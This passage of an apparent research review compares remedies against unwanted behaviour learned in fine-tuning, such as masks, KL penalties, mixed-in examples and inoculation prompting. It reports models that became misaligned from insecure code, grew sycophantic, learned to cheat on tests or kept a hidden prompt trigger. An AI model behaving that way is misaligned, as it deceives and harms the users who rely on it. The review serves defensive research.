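4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

To check the method, the researchers prompted a model to adopt one of 36 known personas. In every run, the method recovered the persona from at least some of the topics.

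They then applied it to a Llama 3 8B model with ten factual edits made directly to its weights. The edited model often strayed into writing about Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and turned profiles of entertainers into profiles of political figures. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, which probably explains part of this. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change.

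A second case was a Llama 2 model that other researchers had made to unlearn Harry Potter. Prompts about values and personality revealed no differences. On prompts to continue a text about a person or group, an average of 10 of the 50 descriptions passed the test. The changed model left more blanks, wrote vaguer text and made more factual errors. These differences were mild. Given one answer from each model, the second language model could tell which was which about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

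The 200 descriptions for one model cost around $18, or about $0.09 each. The method finds only changes that its prompts bring out in typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. Its descriptions also often combine several differences. Pope and colleagues did not apply it to masked training. It would be informative to compare a masked model and a randomly masked model, each against the same original, and see which differences appear in only one of the two reports.

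### How certain is a 23-fold reduction?

In the TAME experiment with Llama, the unmasked student gave 69 misaligned answers out of 800, or 8.6%. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.086 × 0.914 / 800) ≈ 0.0099

and the 95% interval would run from about 6.7 to 10.6%. But the 800 answers came from only eight questions, with 100 answers each, and answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. Masud and Parvez therefore drew new sets of eight questions at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and then resampled the answers within each question. This gives an interval of 3.0 to 14.9%, about three times as wide. On this measure, the 800 answers carry roughly as much information as 85 independent ones. Sampling another thousand answers per question would hardly help, whereas adding questions would.

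The masked student gave three misaligned answers, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.1%. The two intervals don't overlap, so sampling and the choice of questions are unlikely to explain the drop between these two models. The factor of 23 is much less certain, because a count of three is consistent with an expected count from 0.6 to 8.8. Even if the count of 69 were exact and all the answers were independent, the reduction could be from about 8-fold to 110-fold.

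Neither interval covers variation between training runs, which can be large and can't be measured with a single seed per condition. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data with different seeds. Under one of their test prompts, some copies never took on the unwanted persona and others did so up to 90% of the time. The TAME figures support only the claim that misaligned answers fell sharply in one pair of Llama runs and one pair of Qwen runs. To estimate the size of the reduction, the researchers would need several seeds per condition and many more questions.

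### A comparison that includes masks

Scholz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of masks with other remedies. The table shows their results for Spanish. The perplexity mask covers the 25% of tokens to which the original model assigns the lowest probability, and the conflict mask covers tokens in the bottom quarter for both probability and entropy. Elastic weight consolidation uses 10,000 general instruction examples to estimate which weights matter.

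| Method | Translation quality | General tasks | Instructions about translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Standard training | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Perplexity mask | 86.5 | 53.0 | 32.5 |
| Conflict mask | 87.0 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
| EAFT | 87.0 | 57.8 | 31.9 |
| Bottom four layers frozen | 87.0 | 54.3 | 32.5 |
| KL penalty on the translation data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
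| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| General and instruction examples mixed in | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |

Neither loss mask did better than standard training on general tasks, and neither did freezing layers. The model trained with the perplexity mask also learned only half as much. In an earlier stage with a 1-billion-weight model, that mask had preserved 4.1 to 4.5 points more than standard training on Spanish and Arabic, though translation quality was lower. The researchers only slightly adjusted their settings for the larger model, so a better-tuned mask might have done better. They did not test a random mask.

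The conflict mask failed because there was almost nothing to mask. An average batch had 2,773 tokens with low entropy and 2,619 with low probability, but fewer than one with both. The model was unsure how to translate many words but was hardly ever confidently wrong. The explanation behind EAFT may hold for mathematics but explain little about translation.

Mixing in examples of the instructions was the only remedy that preserved most of the ability to follow them, but its benefit depended on the wording of the training prompts. With different wording, the score fell from 67.0 to 33.7.

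Two other comparisons were described earlier. A light KL penalty did nearly as well as the perplexity mask in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and inoculation prompting matched gradient routing when only half of the puzzle prompts allowed cheating. The studies of other remedies below did not test a loss mask, a parameter mask or gradient routing, so they can't show that a mask would have done worse.

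### KL penalties on the model's own text

Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the training examples themselves. The model solved 30 to 38% of arithmetic problems with swapped operator meanings after ordinary training, depending on difficulty, but at most 1% after training with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew.

Marek and colleagues compute the penalty on separate text:

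L = L_new + λ × L_replay

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task and L_replay is the KL divergence from the original model on text that represents its earlier abilities. Developers rarely have the original training data, so the researchers let the model write this text itself before fine-tuning begins.

Choosing what to ask a chat model is difficult. Chat models usually train with a loss mask on the user's messages, so they may be unable to write realistic ones. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text, and it produced text like that in pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Standard training lowered its average score on three tests of science and general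 knowledge. The KL penalty on the model's own text almost entirely prevented this drop, and the model still learned Verilog.

An ordinary next-token loss on the replay text can increase forgetting. This happened with text from another model's training data, perhaps because the model being fine-tuned had to learn that text as well. The KL penalty worked on the same text because it only penalizes changes in the model's predictions.

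The penalty can't create spare capacity. A model of 6 million weights that had trained on 100 billion tokens could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English, whatever the value of λ. Models with spare capacity avoided this trade-off. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, as in the token-masking experiments, but training at a tenth of the rate took about ten times as many steps. With replay, the model could train at a high rate without forgetting much.

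These results concern knowledge and prediction, and the text resembled web pages more than conversations. The penalty may therefore do less for behaviours that appear only in chat, such as refusals. In a masked repair, the penalty could supplement the prompts close to the fault but would not replace them.

A KL penalty can also be used alongside a mask. Liu and colleagues added one to EKSFT because the model's predictions on the masked tokens kept drifting from the original model's, much as p(B) rose in the two-weight model.

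### Mixing in good examples

Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways to prevent emergent misalignment while a model trains on bad code or bad legal, medical or security advice. Besides the KL penalty, they tried:

- LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal representations.
- A persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to those representations during training, so that the weights have less need to learn it.
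- Interleaving, which mixes in harmless general examples amounting to 5% of the data.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is evil.

The best form of interleaving chooses its examples by the score

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where the two losses are those of misaligned models and of the aligned original on the same answer, and ε is a small constant. If an answer has a loss of 1.2 under the misaligned models and 0.8 under the aligned one, it scores about 0.5. The method is close to the attribution scores behind some token masks, except that it finds good examples to add instead of bad tokens to remove. The researchers also dropped refusals, which had made the model's other answers less coherent.

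The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four datasets. A high rate in the trained domain means the model learned what the data taught. This learned behavior is a proxy for a narrow skill a developer might want.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions (%) | Misaligned, trained domain (%) | Incoherent, general questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
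| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random general examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected general examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

Selected examples gave the best overall result, preventing about 95% of the emergent misalignment without interfering with the trained task. The persona vector prevented slightly more of the misalignment, but it also prevented much of the narrow learning and stopped a smaller model from improving at mathematics under reinforcement learning. Each figure in the table comes from a single run.

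Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues had less success with mixing in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and had about 300 examples of good behaviour to protect the model's behaviour outside that task. Adding these examples to the training data did not improve the model's answers to general questions. Giving them more weight improved those answers, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off, as did a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers.

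The two studies used about the same number of good examples (5% of 5,400 is 270), so their disagreement might instead come from the kind of example. Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more diverse set, and examples close to the behaviour they wanted to protect worked best. They also counted any answer scoring below 80 out of 100 as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues used a cut-off of 30.

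In a second experiment, Gemma 2 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user was always right. It became better at mathematics but also more likely to agree with users who were wrong. The most promising remedy was gradient projection, which removes from each update the part along the gradient of the good examples. The results varied widely over six seeds, so the ranking of the remedies is uncertain.

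In the two-weight model, projection can raise p(A) without changing p(B). A parameter mask can't, because it can only allow or forbid each weight's move. Training on A moves the weights by (0.5, 0), and B depends on the direction (1, 1). Removing the part of the move along (1, 1) leaves (0.25, −0.25). This raises p(A) from 0.50 to 0.56 and keeps p(B) at exactly 0.73, because the fall in w₂ cancels the rise in w₁.

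### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt and leaves the responses and their loss alone. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, using the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

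The likely reason is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour easy to predict. If it raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.02 to 0.95, the gradient on that word's logit shrinks from 0.98 to 0.05. The effect resembles a fractional loss mask, but each token's weight depends on how the instruction changes the model's predictions, so nobody has to identify which tokens to mask.

A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues also found that a placebo prompt, which resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaws in the code, had no protective effect. This control serves the same purpose as a random mask, since it shows that the prompt's content matters and not just its presence.

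Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found the method effective in four other settings, such as teaching a model to write code without teaching it to cheat on tests. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better, so a developer can compare candidate prompts without training a model on each. But the developer must know in advance which behaviour to name. In some cases the method made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, or became less effective with longer training.

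It can also leave the model with a trigger for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested it with harmless prompts. Telling the trained model to be "maximally truth-seeking" brought out misaligned answers, but the same prompt did not do this to the original model.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, attribute this to using one prompt for every example, which gives the model no evidence about how to behave under any other. They kept the inoculation prompt on doubtful examples and gave varied ordinary prompts to clearly safe ones. Safe examples made up 5% of the data and were repeated until they filled 25% of the training positions. Across five pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, this reduced the unwanted trait under other prompts to about the level of a model trained only on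 safe data, and preserved more of the wanted trait. Mistaking unsafe examples for safe ones brought the unwanted trait back, but mistaking safe examples for unsafe ones did little harm. The exact inoculation prompt still triggered the unwanted trait.

### Remedies side by side

| Remedy | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Loss mask | Labels or scores for the tokens to exclude | Missed tokens still teach the behaviour, or the model learns too little |
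| Parameter mask | A budget and a rule for choosing weights | Wanted and unwanted behaviour depend on the same weights |
| Lower learning rate or earlier stopping | A target score and a test of old abilities | Training takes longer or teaches less, and behaviours learned together stay together |
| Elastic weight consolidation | General examples for estimating which weights matter | Abilities closely related to the new task may still be lost |
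| KL penalty | The original model and text on which it should not change | On the training data it can block learning, and elsewhere it may protect only what the text covers |
| Mixed-in good examples | Varied examples, preferably selected | Narrow examples protect little, and misalignment may persist behind a cue |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour before training | The same or a similar prompt can bring the behaviour back |
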